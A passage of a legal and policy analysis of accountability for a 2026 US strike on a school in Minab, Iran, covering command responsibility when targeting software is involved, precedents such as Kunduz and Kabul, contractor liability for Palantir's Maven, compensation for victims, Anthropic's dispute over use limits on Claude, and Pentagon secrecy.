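Kumar also argues that the Pentagon's cuts to its civilian harm programme and its removal of senior military lawyers are further evidence of recklessness above the level of the targeting staff, if these changes weakened the checks on targets. To convict a particular leader on that basis, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the leader knew the cuts created a substantial risk of unlawful strikes. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge for service members,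 since it requires proof only of negligence.

### Command responsibility when the subordinate is software

A commander who approves an attack is directly responsible for that decision. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that makes commanders liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Just Security describes a higher threshold, which requires that the commander knew or consciously disregarded clear information. The statute applies that threshold to civilian superiors, so it might protect a defence secretary but would not protect a general.

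Even under the lower threshold, a commander is responsible only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software cannot commit one because it has no intent that a court could recognise. If Maven proposed the school and everyone below the commander honestly trusted it, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The same would be true if a human analyst had made an innocent or negligent mistake, so AI did not create this limit.

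However, AI could make this limit matter more often. If an analyst knowingly reported a civilian building as a military one and it was attacked, a commander who ignored signs of this could be liable for the analyst's crime. If software generated the same false target, command responsibility would not apply, even if the commander had ignored signs of the error. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision to rely on the software was criminal, which again raises the dispute over recklessness.

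### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the responsibility gap argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes, and asks who that would be if an autonomous weapon with advanced AI attacked the wrong target. The programmers might have warned that this could happen, and the more the weapon learns and decides for itself, the less they can predict its choices. The commander cannot control those choices, so blaming the commander would be unfair. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that nobody would be responsible and that using such weapons would be unethical.

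Sparrow's argument applies only loosely to Minab. He was writing about weapons that choose their own targets, whereas US procedures required a person to approve this target. That person could have rejected it or asked for a recheck, so there was no comparable loss of control.

A different gap in responsibility may remain, because many people each contributed a little and perhaps none did enough to deserve punishment. An analyst may have recorded the change in the wrong system, an officer may have trusted the label, and a commander may have trusted the process. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. It is much older than AI, but software makes it worse because everyone involved can also blame the software.

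One reply to Sparrow is that people remain answerable for choosing, testing and trusting the tool. Even if nobody can predict how a system will behave, somebody decided to use it for lethal decisions. At Minab, those people would include the officials who put Maven into use without a settled training programme, and any supervisor who let staff depend on a check that did not exist. The reply is convincing about moral and political responsibility, but it is less useful in a criminal court, because those decisions are far removed from the deaths and the people who made them may have expected the tool to make strikes safer.

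Crootof accepts that there may sometimes be no guilty person. She thinks it right that people are criminally liable only if they acted willfully, and that states are responsible only if they committed a wrongful act, but she writes that together these standards "create a legal loophole for accidents". In *War Torts* (2022), she proposed that states should pay for the civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not the act was lawful. Many legal systems similarly require a company that uses explosives to pay if a blast damages a neighbour's house, however careful the company was.

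Under such a system, the families at Minab would only have to show that a US missile killed their relatives. They would not need the target file or have to find out what Maven displayed, which is a considerable advantage while the Pentagon withholds its findings. Crootof also expects states to take more care if their mistakes cost them money. But a rich state might treat the payments as a routine cost of war, and a family compensated without a finding of fault would not learn from the payment whether anyone did wrong. The larger obstacle is that no international system of this kind exists, and the states that fight most often would have to agree to pay for it.

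### What investigators concluded about Minab

Human rights groups reached their first conclusions in March, when little was public. Human Rights Watch, among the firmest, said on 12 March that the reported findings showed a violation of the laws of war and not a "blameless mistake". Two weeks later, Human Rights Watch (2026) told the UN Human Rights Council that the United States should investigate the attack as a war crime. Amnesty International said conditionally that the strike could be a case of recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack. The International Commission of Jurists (2026) also called for an investigation into a potential war crime. Kumar reports that on 2 April, more than 100 US-based experts in international law said the strike was probably unlawful and could be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless.

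*The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) argues that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public quick answers after attacks that kill civilians. The legality of an attack depends largely on what the attackers knew and checked, which outsiders can rarely see at first.

In July, several UN special rapporteurs, who are independent experts, wrote to the US government about the Minab strike. In their letter, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026), they raised the obligation to investigate attacks that cause civilian casualties. They also described almost all of the dead as women and girls, which contradicts the breakdown of deaths in Iranian state media.

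On 17 September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran attributed two strikes on 28 February to the United States, one on the school and one on a sports facility, and found reasonable grounds to believe that both were war crimes (Le Poidevin, 2026). YAC News quotes the mission's conclusion that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and that neither a stray missile nor collateral damage explained the destruction. The mission, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters, also accused Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity in that crackdown.

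The mission found grounds to believe that the United States had committed the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, which it attributed to a reckless failure to verify the target, according to Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*. It did not accuse the United States of deliberately attacking a school. The mission had judged Israel's 2025 strike on Tehran's Evin prison more severely, finding reasonable grounds to believe that Israel had committed the crime of "intentionally directing attacks against a civilian object", Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The difference suggests that the mission had no evidence that US planners knew the Minab building was a school.

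*The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's legal reasoning, while maintaining that both the United States and Israel undoubtedly committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona makes the milder criticism that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. One difficulty is that an indiscriminate attack usually means one that is not aimed at a specific military objective, such as rockets scattered over a city, but by the mission's own account the missiles at Minab hit the building they were meant to hit. A possible defence of the mission's position is that attackers who have not checked what a building is are aiming only at coordinates. But a court could reasonably conclude that this was a precise attack on the wrong object, and that the failure to verify was a separate violation.

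The finding is also provisional. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and the mission acknowledged that it had no US replies to its questions and no full account of the Pentagon's investigation. It urged the United States to compensate the victims fully (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026), but it cannot bring criminal cases itself (CNA, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

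### Which courts could hear a case?

The ICC can normally act only if a crime took place in a member state or the suspect is a citizen of one. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by a special declaration, but this would also expose Iranian officials to prosecution, including for the crimes against humanity that the UN mission described. The UN Security Council can also refer a situation to the court, but the United States could veto that.

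Even if the ICC had jurisdiction, its prosecutor would have difficulty finding a charge that fits the strike. The Rome Statute covers intentional attacks on civilian objects and, according to Just Security, a mistake based on old data falls well short of that. The statute also does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime, so the ICC could not simply adopt the UN mission's finding as a charge.

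The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states and could in principle order reparation, but only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. Iran has sued the United States there before under a 1955 friendship treaty, but the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2018, and there is no obvious alternative basis for jurisdiction. Iranian courts could claim jurisdiction because the strike took place in Iran, but the United States would not hand over its personnel. Courts in some other countries can try war crimes committed anywhere, though many require the suspect to be present, and foreign officials may claim immunity.

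US courts have the clearest jurisdiction over the people involved. The federal war crimes statute applies to both military and civilian personnel but, according to Just Security, excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks. The statute also lets the Secretaries of Defense and State advise on a possible prosecution, so the head of the department under investigation could influence whether a case went ahead. Military prosecutors can use courts-martial instead. Kumar writes that the military code has no separate list of war crimes, so they would have to charge an ordinary offence such as murder or manslaughter, or the lesser offence of dereliction of duty.

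## What consequences follow in practice for soldiers, companies and victims?

After past US strikes that killed civilians by mistake, soldiers usually received reprimands or no punishment, and families received small payments or none. Suppliers of military equipment have rarely had to answer in court. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the military had disciplined anyone for the Minab strike or offered money to the families. Lawmakers demanded the findings of the internal review in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon is still withholding them, so it may have taken some action in private.

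### From investigation to punishment

The US military normally begins with an administrative investigation. A commander appoints an officer to collect documents and statements, decide what probably happened and recommend changes or discipline. The officer only has to find that a fact is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Commanders then choose among several measures. The mildest are counselling and retraining. A letter of reprimand can end an officer's career if promotion boards see it. Commanders can also remove people from their posts or impose minor penalties, such as loss of pay, without a trial, but only a court-martial can convict someone of a crime.

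These are the charges under military law that best fit a strike caused by carelessness:

| Charge | State of mind required | Maximum confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Dereliction of duty through neglect, resulting in death | Knew or should have known of a duty, and failed to take reasonable care in performing it | 18 months |
| Willful dereliction, resulting in death | Knew of the duty and deliberately did not perform it | 2 years |
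| Negligent homicide | Simple negligence | 3 years |
| Involuntary manslaughter | Culpable negligence, meaning disregard for a foreseeable danger to others | 10 years |

Both homicide charges require an unlawful killing. Military law excuses deaths caused in the proper performance of a duty, and an honest and reasonable mistake about the target is a defence. Dereliction is easier to prove because the offence is neglecting a duty, but the prosecutor must identify a specific duty, such as an order to recheck fixed sites before approving them as targets.

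Since the end of 2023, independent military prosecutors have decided whether to bring manslaughter charges, while commanders still decide on dereliction charges. A commander who preferred a reprimand could therefore not block a manslaughter case alone. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring these charges, but commanders have only two years to impose minor penalties without a trial, which for the Minab strike means until February 2028.

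Courts-martial can rarely try civilians, who make up much of the Defense Intelligence Agency. A civilian analyst who left the school's record uncorrected would probably face workplace discipline at most. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the closest precedent for an error in target intelligence, also led only to workplace discipline. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and it praised an employee who had questioned the target beforehand.

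### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

Early on 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The organisation had given US forces the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on the no-strike list.

The crew had taken off early to answer an urgent call, without a full briefing or the no-strike list. Equipment then failed in flight, so headquarters could not send them the missing information. They were looking for a government building that the Taliban had reportedly seized, but the coordinates they received pointed to an open field. They searched nearby for a building that fitted the description and settled on the hospital, about 300 metres away. Roughly a minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, which had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match in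 time.

Central Command published a redacted report in April 2016. It blamed human error compounded by equipment and procedural failures, and listed fatigue and a high pace of operations as contributing factors. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures ranging from removal from command to retraining. It brought no criminal charges because investigators concluded that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. Doctors Without Borders called the punishments out of proportion to the harm and asked for an independent investigation, which never took place.

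### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, US forces in Kabul were expecting another attack. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. They had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, and drone crews followed one for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid organisation. Observers mistook his errands for attack preparations and water containers for explosives. A US missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

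The Pentagon first defended the strike, then admitted on 17 September that it had been a mistake. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, found errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs). But he found no violation of the law of war and called the strike an honest mistake. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer who wasn't looking for a child could easily miss the child. In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted two senior commanders' advice not to punish anyone.

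Crootof argues that confirmation bias led the operators in both the Kunduz and Kabul strikes to treat ambiguous information as evidence of a legitimate target. The disciplinary outcomes differed, probably mainly because the Kunduz investigators could point to rules and procedures that people had failed to follow, while the Kabul review described people who had followed the process but misread what they saw.

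CNN's sources claim that commanders dismissed warnings that targets had to be vetted again. If so, investigators could treat the Minab strike as a failure to follow a requirement, as at Kunduz. If officers instead believed a label that was marked as valid in the system, the Pentagon could reason as it did after Kabul.

### When many small errors add up

The reasoning after Kabul is somewhat persuasive when many people each contributed a little to the error. It would be unfair to punish an analyst for 155 deaths over one neglected database entry when six other people could have caught the error. Harsh punishment can also make people hide their mistakes, which makes the next error harder to prevent.

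The argument is a good reason not to charge a junior analyst with manslaughter, but it does not rule out a charge of dereliction, which does not require one person to have caused the whole disaster. Someone designed the process, set its pace and decided which checks to drop. If investigators examine only the individual steps, they can find that every step was excusable and never ask whether the person responsible for the whole process acted reasonably. An organisation could then reduce everyone's exposure to blame by dividing the work more finely.

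The US Navy has taken a stricter approach at sea. Crootof mentions the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, whose confusing navigation interface led to errors and a collision that killed ten sailors in 2017. The ship's commander and a chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the steering system pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, and the Navy removed the admiral in charge of the fleet. The sentences were light, but the Navy still held people responsible for failing to prepare the crew for a poorly designed interface.

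A ship's captain by tradition answers for everything on board, but targeting has no exact equivalent. Responsibility for the Minab record passed between an intelligence agency in Washington, a regional headquarters and the officers who approved the list. The people killed at Minab were foreign civilians, and their families have less influence in Washington than the families of US sailors.

Using AI in targeting can make the argument from small errors more persuasive. An officer accused of neglect can say that the command supplied an approved tool and expected staff to use it. A court would then ask how a reasonable officer with the same training would have acted. Since Maven had no settled training programme, such an officer might not have known that the software did not check for old records. Less training weakens the military's case against the user and strengthens the case against whoever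 put the software into service. But investigators usually start with the people who handled the target, and may never reach procurement officials.

Software can also remove a duty without anyone formally abolishing it. If an analyst was once responsible for checking the age of each record, but headquarters gradually came to assume that Maven would do it, investigators might find after a mistake that the check was no longer anyone's job. Staff cuts have the same effect. According to Erfan, no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. If the Pentagon had already abolished the post responsible for that review, nobody can be reprimanded for omitting it.

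AI could make discipline easier in one respect, because a digital platform can record who opened a file, for how long, and whether a warning was on the screen. At Kunduz, investigators had to rely partly on the memories of tired people. Good logs could show that an officer dismissed a specific warning in two seconds, or clear an officer who never saw one. The public does not know what logs Maven kept or whether investigators obtained them.

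### Palantir and contractor liability

Palantir says it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in that data. This may accurately describe its contract, and it would be unreasonable to expect a supplier to know what is on every plot of land in Iran. But the statement leaves open whether Palantir knew that users expected Maven to find such faults, and whether it told them that Maven did not.

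After the strike, Palantir added functions that, in a description Erfan quotes, "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". US courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. The change matters more for future strikes, because if Palantir now says that Maven finds stale intelligence and Maven misses some, the company can no longer argue that the software was never meant to find it.

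The US Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but excludes claims arising from the military's combat activities in wartime. Courts have sometimes extended similar protection to military suppliers. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, victims' families sued the government and companies that built the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 1992, holding that no duty of care was owed to people targeted in authorised combat and that suits against the manufacturers would undermine this rule.

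The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* has since narrowed such protection. Winston Hencely, a soldier, was badly injured in 2016 when a suicide bomber attacked a US base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a Fluor subcontractor on the base, and the Army blamed the attack mainly on Fluor's poor supervision. Lower courts threw out Hencely's suit because it arose from combat activities, but the Supreme Court revived it in April 2026 by six votes to three. It held that the exclusion protects the military's own decisions and does not cover a contractor that acts without the military's authority or against its instructions.

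The U.S. Supreme Court drew on its 1988 decision in *Boyle*, about a Marine pilot who drowned because a helicopter's escape hatch opened outward, as the government's contract required. Under *Boyle*, a manufacturer is protected from a claim over a design defect if

1. the government approved precise specifications,
2. the equipment met them, and
3. the supplier warned the government of the dangers it knew about.

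The court contrasted the helicopter with an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling power. The manufacturer could add a safety feature without breaking the contract, so it would generally have no protection if it left one out. A manufacturer usually has no protection either when the government buys a stock product as it is.

Maven could resemble either case. If the Pentagon specified exactly how Maven should display old records, and Palantir complied and gave the necessary warnings, a missing alert resembles the helicopter hatch. If the Pentagon ordered a fast targeting platform and the contract did not mention old records, the missing alert looks more like the air conditioner. The relevant contract terms are not public.

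Even in the second case, a suit by the Minab families would be difficult. They would have to show that a defect in the software caused the deaths, although the wrong label came from the government and an officer approved the target. A court could decide that they were really challenging the military's choice of target, which *Hencely* leaves protected. The government could also withhold evidence as a state secret. The dissenting judges warned that suits like Hencely's would force courts to examine military decisions, because contractors would defend themselves by blaming the military. Palantir would probably do that by pointing to the database.

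According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), Congress could pass a law shielding contractors in combat, as it did for atomic weapons testing, or restrict their protection further. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider their risks and prices. The threat of liability may therefore influence companies even if no victim of an airstrike ever wins a case.

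Crootof wrote the day after the decision that military contractors are indemnified against product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. An indemnified company, unlike an immune one, can lose in court, but the government pays. *Hencely* does not prevent the government from indemnifying contractors, and it is not public whether the Maven contract includes indemnity.

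Contracts could settle much of this in advance. They could require a supplier to list what the software does not check, display the age of each record, report the share of outdated records the software missed in tests, and preserve logs after a strike. They could also deny indemnity to a company that hid a known fault. With clear requirements, a supplier's liability would depend more on whether it had met them. But the government would have to enforce them, and it may be reluctant to publicise the failure of a system it chose.

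### Anthropic's limits on use

A supplier can also try to control how the military uses its product. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war began. In March, the Pentagon declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

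On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks. In a separate case under a different rule, a federal judge in California had found that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to do so. No decision had been reported by early December.

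Crootof sees the dispute as a supplier warning that its product was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but thinks companies are generally a poor check because they profit from selling to the military. Anthropic's limits would probably have made no difference at Minab. A system that ranks targets for an officer to approve is not autonomous warfare in the usual sense, so the company's terms appear to have allowed it.

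### Why victims usually cannot claim compensation

The Minab families cannot realistically sue the US government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which excludes combat activities and claims that arise abroad. The Foreign Claims Act lets the military compensate people in other countries for accidents, such as a lorry hitting a house, but it also excludes combat. The usual justification is that commanders should not have to weigh the risk of lawsuits during a battle, and that courts are badly placed to judge their decisions. This is a stronger argument for barring suits against officers than for leaving families without compensation, since a government fund could pay the families without putting any commander on trial.

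The military can make condolence payments instead. These are voluntary and are not an admission of fault. A commander decides whether to offer a payment and how much it will be, and the family has no right to demand one or appeal the decision. The Pentagon reported making more than $29 million in such payments in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2003 and 2006, where the normal limit was $2,500 for a death. Congress authorised up to $3 million a year from 2020, for use in any country. In the first year the Pentagon paid nothing, although it acknowledged killing 23 civilians.

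Larger payments have usually come through agreements between governments:

| Incident | Payment | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | $61.8 million for 248 Iranians: $300,000 for each wage earner, $150,000 for each other victim | Settlement with Iran in 1996, with no admission of liability |
| Chinese embassy, 1999 | $4.5 million for three dead and the injured | Agreement with China |
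| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | $6,000 for each death, $3,000 for each injury | Condolence payments |
| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | Amount not disclosed | Condolence payments and help with relocation, offered in October 2021 |
| Minab school, 2026 | No offer reported | None |

At the Kunduz rates, payments would come to $930,000 for the 155 deaths that Iranian state media listed and $285,000 for the 95 reported wounded. The total of about $1.2 million is well below the annual limit. At the airliner rates, payments for the deaths of 120 children and 35 adults would come to $28.5 million, if all the adults earned wages. Paying that amount would require a separate agreement or a new decision by Congress.

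Eligibility is therefore a bigger obstacle to a condolence payment than money. The programme was built for wars in which US troops lived among the people they compensated and wanted their goodwill. As written in 2019, the law required a commander to find that the recipient was friendly to the United States. The children were civilians whatever their parents did, but the payment would go to the parents. AP's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago* (2026) describes the school as one of many set up for children of families tied to the Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions. The United States lists the Guard as a terrorist organisation, so paying a parent who serves in it could also conflict with US sanctions.

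The families have turned to an Iranian court. Press TV's *'They never came home'* (2026) reported on 30 November that bereaved relatives and survivors had spoken at the first civil hearing in Tehran. A judgment would be difficult to enforce, since the United States does not accept the authority of Iranian courts over its military. In 2023 a Tehran court ordered the United States to pay about $50 billion for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and there has been no sign of payment since. An award could still give Iran something to bargain with. The airliner settlement, which took eight years, also ended a case that Iran had brought, though at the International Court of Justice.

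President Ronald Reagan offered payments to the airliner victims' families eight days after the aircraft was shot down, when the United States had already acknowledged firing the missiles. In late June 2026, almost four months after the Minab strike, President Trump said he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible, AP reported. In July he conceded that a US mistake was possible. A condolence payment would not legally admit fault, but the United States would find it hard to offer one while denying that its forces hit the school.

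## Why are official reviews of such strikes hard to obtain?

The US military usually investigates its own strikes and decides how much to publish. No law requires it to release its investigation of a particular strike, and Congress and the courts are slow to make it do so. AI adds another obstacle because investigators can describe what the software did only if somebody kept a record. In at least one case, the military has said it has no way of knowing what the software did.

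### The Minab review from March to December

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, the routine check of what a strike hit and how badly. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that these stages already indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to establish what happened. Three sources told Cohen that commanders almost always order this stage right after a noteworthy strike. By early July, nobody had ordered it for the Minab strike.

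The Pentagon had announced a separate investigation in March, assigned to a general from outside Central Command. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, and the findings reached Central Command in April. But according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026), the report was believed to have been completed in May. Both dates can be right if Central Command asked for more work on the April version.

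Democrats in Congress had started asking about AI by then. Forty-six senators wrote to the Pentagon in early March, and on 12 March more than 120 House members asked whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. If so, they asked, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" They were still waiting for an official explanation on 24 March, Air Force Times reported.

On 13 July, more than two dozen Democratic senators gave the administration a week to disclose the findings. They asked for an unclassified version and a list of specific corrective actions. A Pentagon official told Stewart and Ali that the investigation was ongoing. A month later, in *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, demanded a firm date for the report.

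In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the report's release before the elections of 3 November. According to Crust News's account of the Bloomberg story, the report had been nearly finished for months. O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it on 26 November. No news of a release had appeared by early December, nine months after the strike. Central Command published a redacted report on the Kunduz hospital attack less than seven months after it happened.

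### The Pentagon's reasons and its critics

The Pentagon's main explanation is that the case is complicated. Admiral Cooper said in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school stood on an active missile base. A US official told Cohen that the delay after April was needed to look further into failures that went back years.

The same official defended the decision not to ask the DIA for the third stage, saying that the new investigation was meant to replace it and that the Pentagon wanted a body independent of the agencies involved in the strike. This concern is reasonable, because the DIA reportedly supplied the label that marked the school as a military target, so its analysts would have been reviewing their own agency's mistake. But the DIA had already taken part in the earlier stages, and one of Cohen's sources said that both inquiries could have gone ahead at the same time,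 with the DIA's analysis used as evidence in the new investigation.

That source gave a less flattering explanation, that the Pentagon was "in damage control". In June 2025, after US forces bombed Iranian nuclear sites, the DIA carried out a third-stage assessment without a request. The assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the press found out about it. The DIA's director later lost his job. The source said senior leaders did not want this to happen again.

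Other critics think the Pentagon withheld the report because of the elections. A policy analyst quoted in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) wrote sardonically that the administration did not "want to remind voters" of the children's deaths. The reported timing is the best evidence for this reading, since an election date has no bearing on how long a missile strike investigation takes. However, the only sources for the instruction to staff are unnamed. The Pentagon also continued to withhold the report after the vote, so the elections cannot be the whole explanation. The report may still need work, or leaders may have other reasons to avoid publicity.

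Secrecy inside the military is harder to justify. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews and let only a handful of officers read them, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. The command could reasonably have protected the witnesses' names and still circulated a one-page warning about old records.

### When the military investigates itself

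A 2023 Pentagon instruction sets out how a command should handle a report of civilian harm. Staff first establish the date, time and place, then look for a US operation that could have caused the harm. If they find none, they may recommend stopping there. Otherwise they assess whether US forces "more likely than not" harmed civilians. A commander can order a fuller investigation if the case is serious or someone may have broken the rules.

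Reviewers must be objective and must not have been directly involved in the strike, but they can belong to the same command. The commander or a delegate then approves the assessment or sends it back with further guidance. For the Minab review, the Pentagon went further and chose an outside general, but the general still delivered the findings to Central Command, the headquarters under investigation. The general's independence may have improved the findings, but nobody outside the chain of command gained a right to see them.

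It makes sense for the military to review its own strikes because it has the strike video, mission plans and intelligence, and can order its personnel to give evidence. Outside groups often have better access to survivors and local hospitals. Reviews are weaker when a command does not use these groups' findings or has too few people to do so.

Central Command was still assessing 15 reports of harm in Yemen on 1 February 2026, almost nine months after that campaign ended. In May, Cooper and his staff spent one weekend on the 39 reported incidents in Iran. If five people had each worked 24 hours that weekend, they could have given each incident about three hours of work. That may be enough to compare a place and date with a list of US strikes, which is all the first step requires, but it is not enough to interview witnesses or resolve an uncertain location. Just Security's *Congress Can Act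 Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* argues that Cooper's conclusion that only Minab matched a US strike contradicts outside reporting and the Pentagon's procedures.

The Pentagon's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, can investigate without a commander's request and publish the results, but cannot make the Pentagon fix the problems it finds. In 2026 the office reported that the Pentagon had not fully achieved any of the objectives in its civilian harm action plan by the end of September 2025. The office recommended a plan for complying with the law, but the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, replied that the Pentagon already complied. Just Security reports that the administration had abruptly dismissed the previous Inspector General, and that the successor's earlier ties to the administration have raised doubts about the office's independence.

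### The annual report on civilian casualties

Section 1057 of the 2018 defence act, the nearest thing to a legal duty to publish, requires the Pentagon to report each year on civilians killed or injured by US operations. For each incident, the report must give the date, the place, the type of operation (air or ground) and the number of casualties, according to MilitarySpot's *DoD Releases 2024 Civilian Casualties Report* (2025). The department must also describe how it assesses reports of harm, but it does not have to publish the investigation behind any figure. For example, it never released its second review of the attack near Barisha.

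The law sets a deadline of 1 May. The report on 2025 reached Congress on 11 August. In the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) (the Pentagon now uses that name), the total for the year is 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, all in three air strikes in Yemen:

| Date in 2025 | Place | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
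| 6 April | Sanaa | 5 | 25 |
| 17 April | Ras Isa port | 80 | 171 |
| 28 April | Saada | 68 | 47 |

The accompanying text reverses the figures for Saada, giving 47 killed and 68 injured, which is a careless mistake in a document whose main purpose is to count the dead. The table is probably right, because its figures add up to the official totals and an official separately told Turse that one attack had killed 68 people (*Total Whitewash*, 2026).

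The count is also incomplete because it leaves out the 15 Yemen incidents still under assessment. The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counted at least 238 civilians killed in the same campaign, so the Pentagon has acknowledged about 64 percent of that number. Nobody from the units involved interviewed witnesses or visited the sites of the three strikes. The Department of War says this was because the area was contested, which is a fair reason for not visiting the sites but not for ruling out phone interviews.

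The Pentagon recorded no civilian deaths from its strikes on alleged drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, which is a larger omission if the dead count as civilians. Turse puts the number killed in those strikes in 2025 at more than 120. The administration calls the victims "narcoterrorists" without giving evidence, while many legal experts call the strikes unlawful killings. Counting the dead as civilians would have raised the Pentagon's total above 270. Two officials who spoke to Turse dismissed the report, one of them as a "total whitewash".

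For each Yemen strike, the department provides a short paragraph that does not explain why civilians died, whether anyone made a mistake or whether the military disciplined anyone. The department considered condolence payments inappropriate in all three cases, and Finley (2026) points out in *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* that it did not say why. The department also does not mention AI. It estimates that the report cost about $2,450 to prepare, but the previous year's report has the same estimate with the same April 2025 date, so staff may have copied it.

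The annual reports do sometimes correct the record of past operations. The latest one acknowledges that a 2018 operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, killed eight civilians, and that a 2018 strike in Somalia killed a teenager in addition to the two civilians already acknowledged. After civil society groups sent new information about the Somali strike, staff reopened the assessment and examined the footage with new methods. Outside evidence can therefore change the official record, but these two corrections took about eight years.

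The Minab strike does not appear in the 2025 report because it happened in 2026. It belongs in the next report, due on 1 May 2027, where the Pentagon could probably meet the law's requirements with one row in a table and a paragraph of text.

### Freedom of information and the courts

Anyone, including a foreign citizen, can request US government records under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency normally has 20 working days to respond, though complicated requests often take years. It must release whatever it can reasonably separate from protected material, but several exemptions could cover much of a strike review:

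| Exemption | What it protects | Possible use in the Minab case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | Satellite images, intelligence sources, targeting methods |
| 3 | Information that another law keeps secret | Names of personnel in overseas or sensitive units |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | How Palantir's software works |
| 5 | Internal deliberations and legal advice | Drafts, recommendations and lawyers' opinions |
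| 6 and 7(C) | Personal privacy | Identities of witnesses and officers |
| 7(A) | Records whose release could disrupt law enforcement | Evidence, if prosecutors open a case |

The Pentagon still calls the investigation ongoing, which could help it withhold the report under Exemption 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court let two wildlife agencies withhold draft opinions even though the agencies had issued no later opinions on the proposal in question. The Pentagon could similarly argue that an unapproved report is only a draft. Courts generally expect agencies to release facts that can be separated from deliberations, so the argument would be weaker for a timeline of events than for a recommendation about whom to punish.

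Classification is a more serious obstacle. A 2009 executive order bars officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment. But an outsider can rarely prove an official's motive, and a document about a mistake may also reveal a real secret, such as how sharp a satellite's pictures are. Cohen's sources said the Pentagon and Central Command had begun to restrict even basic planning details that the services used to share with one another.

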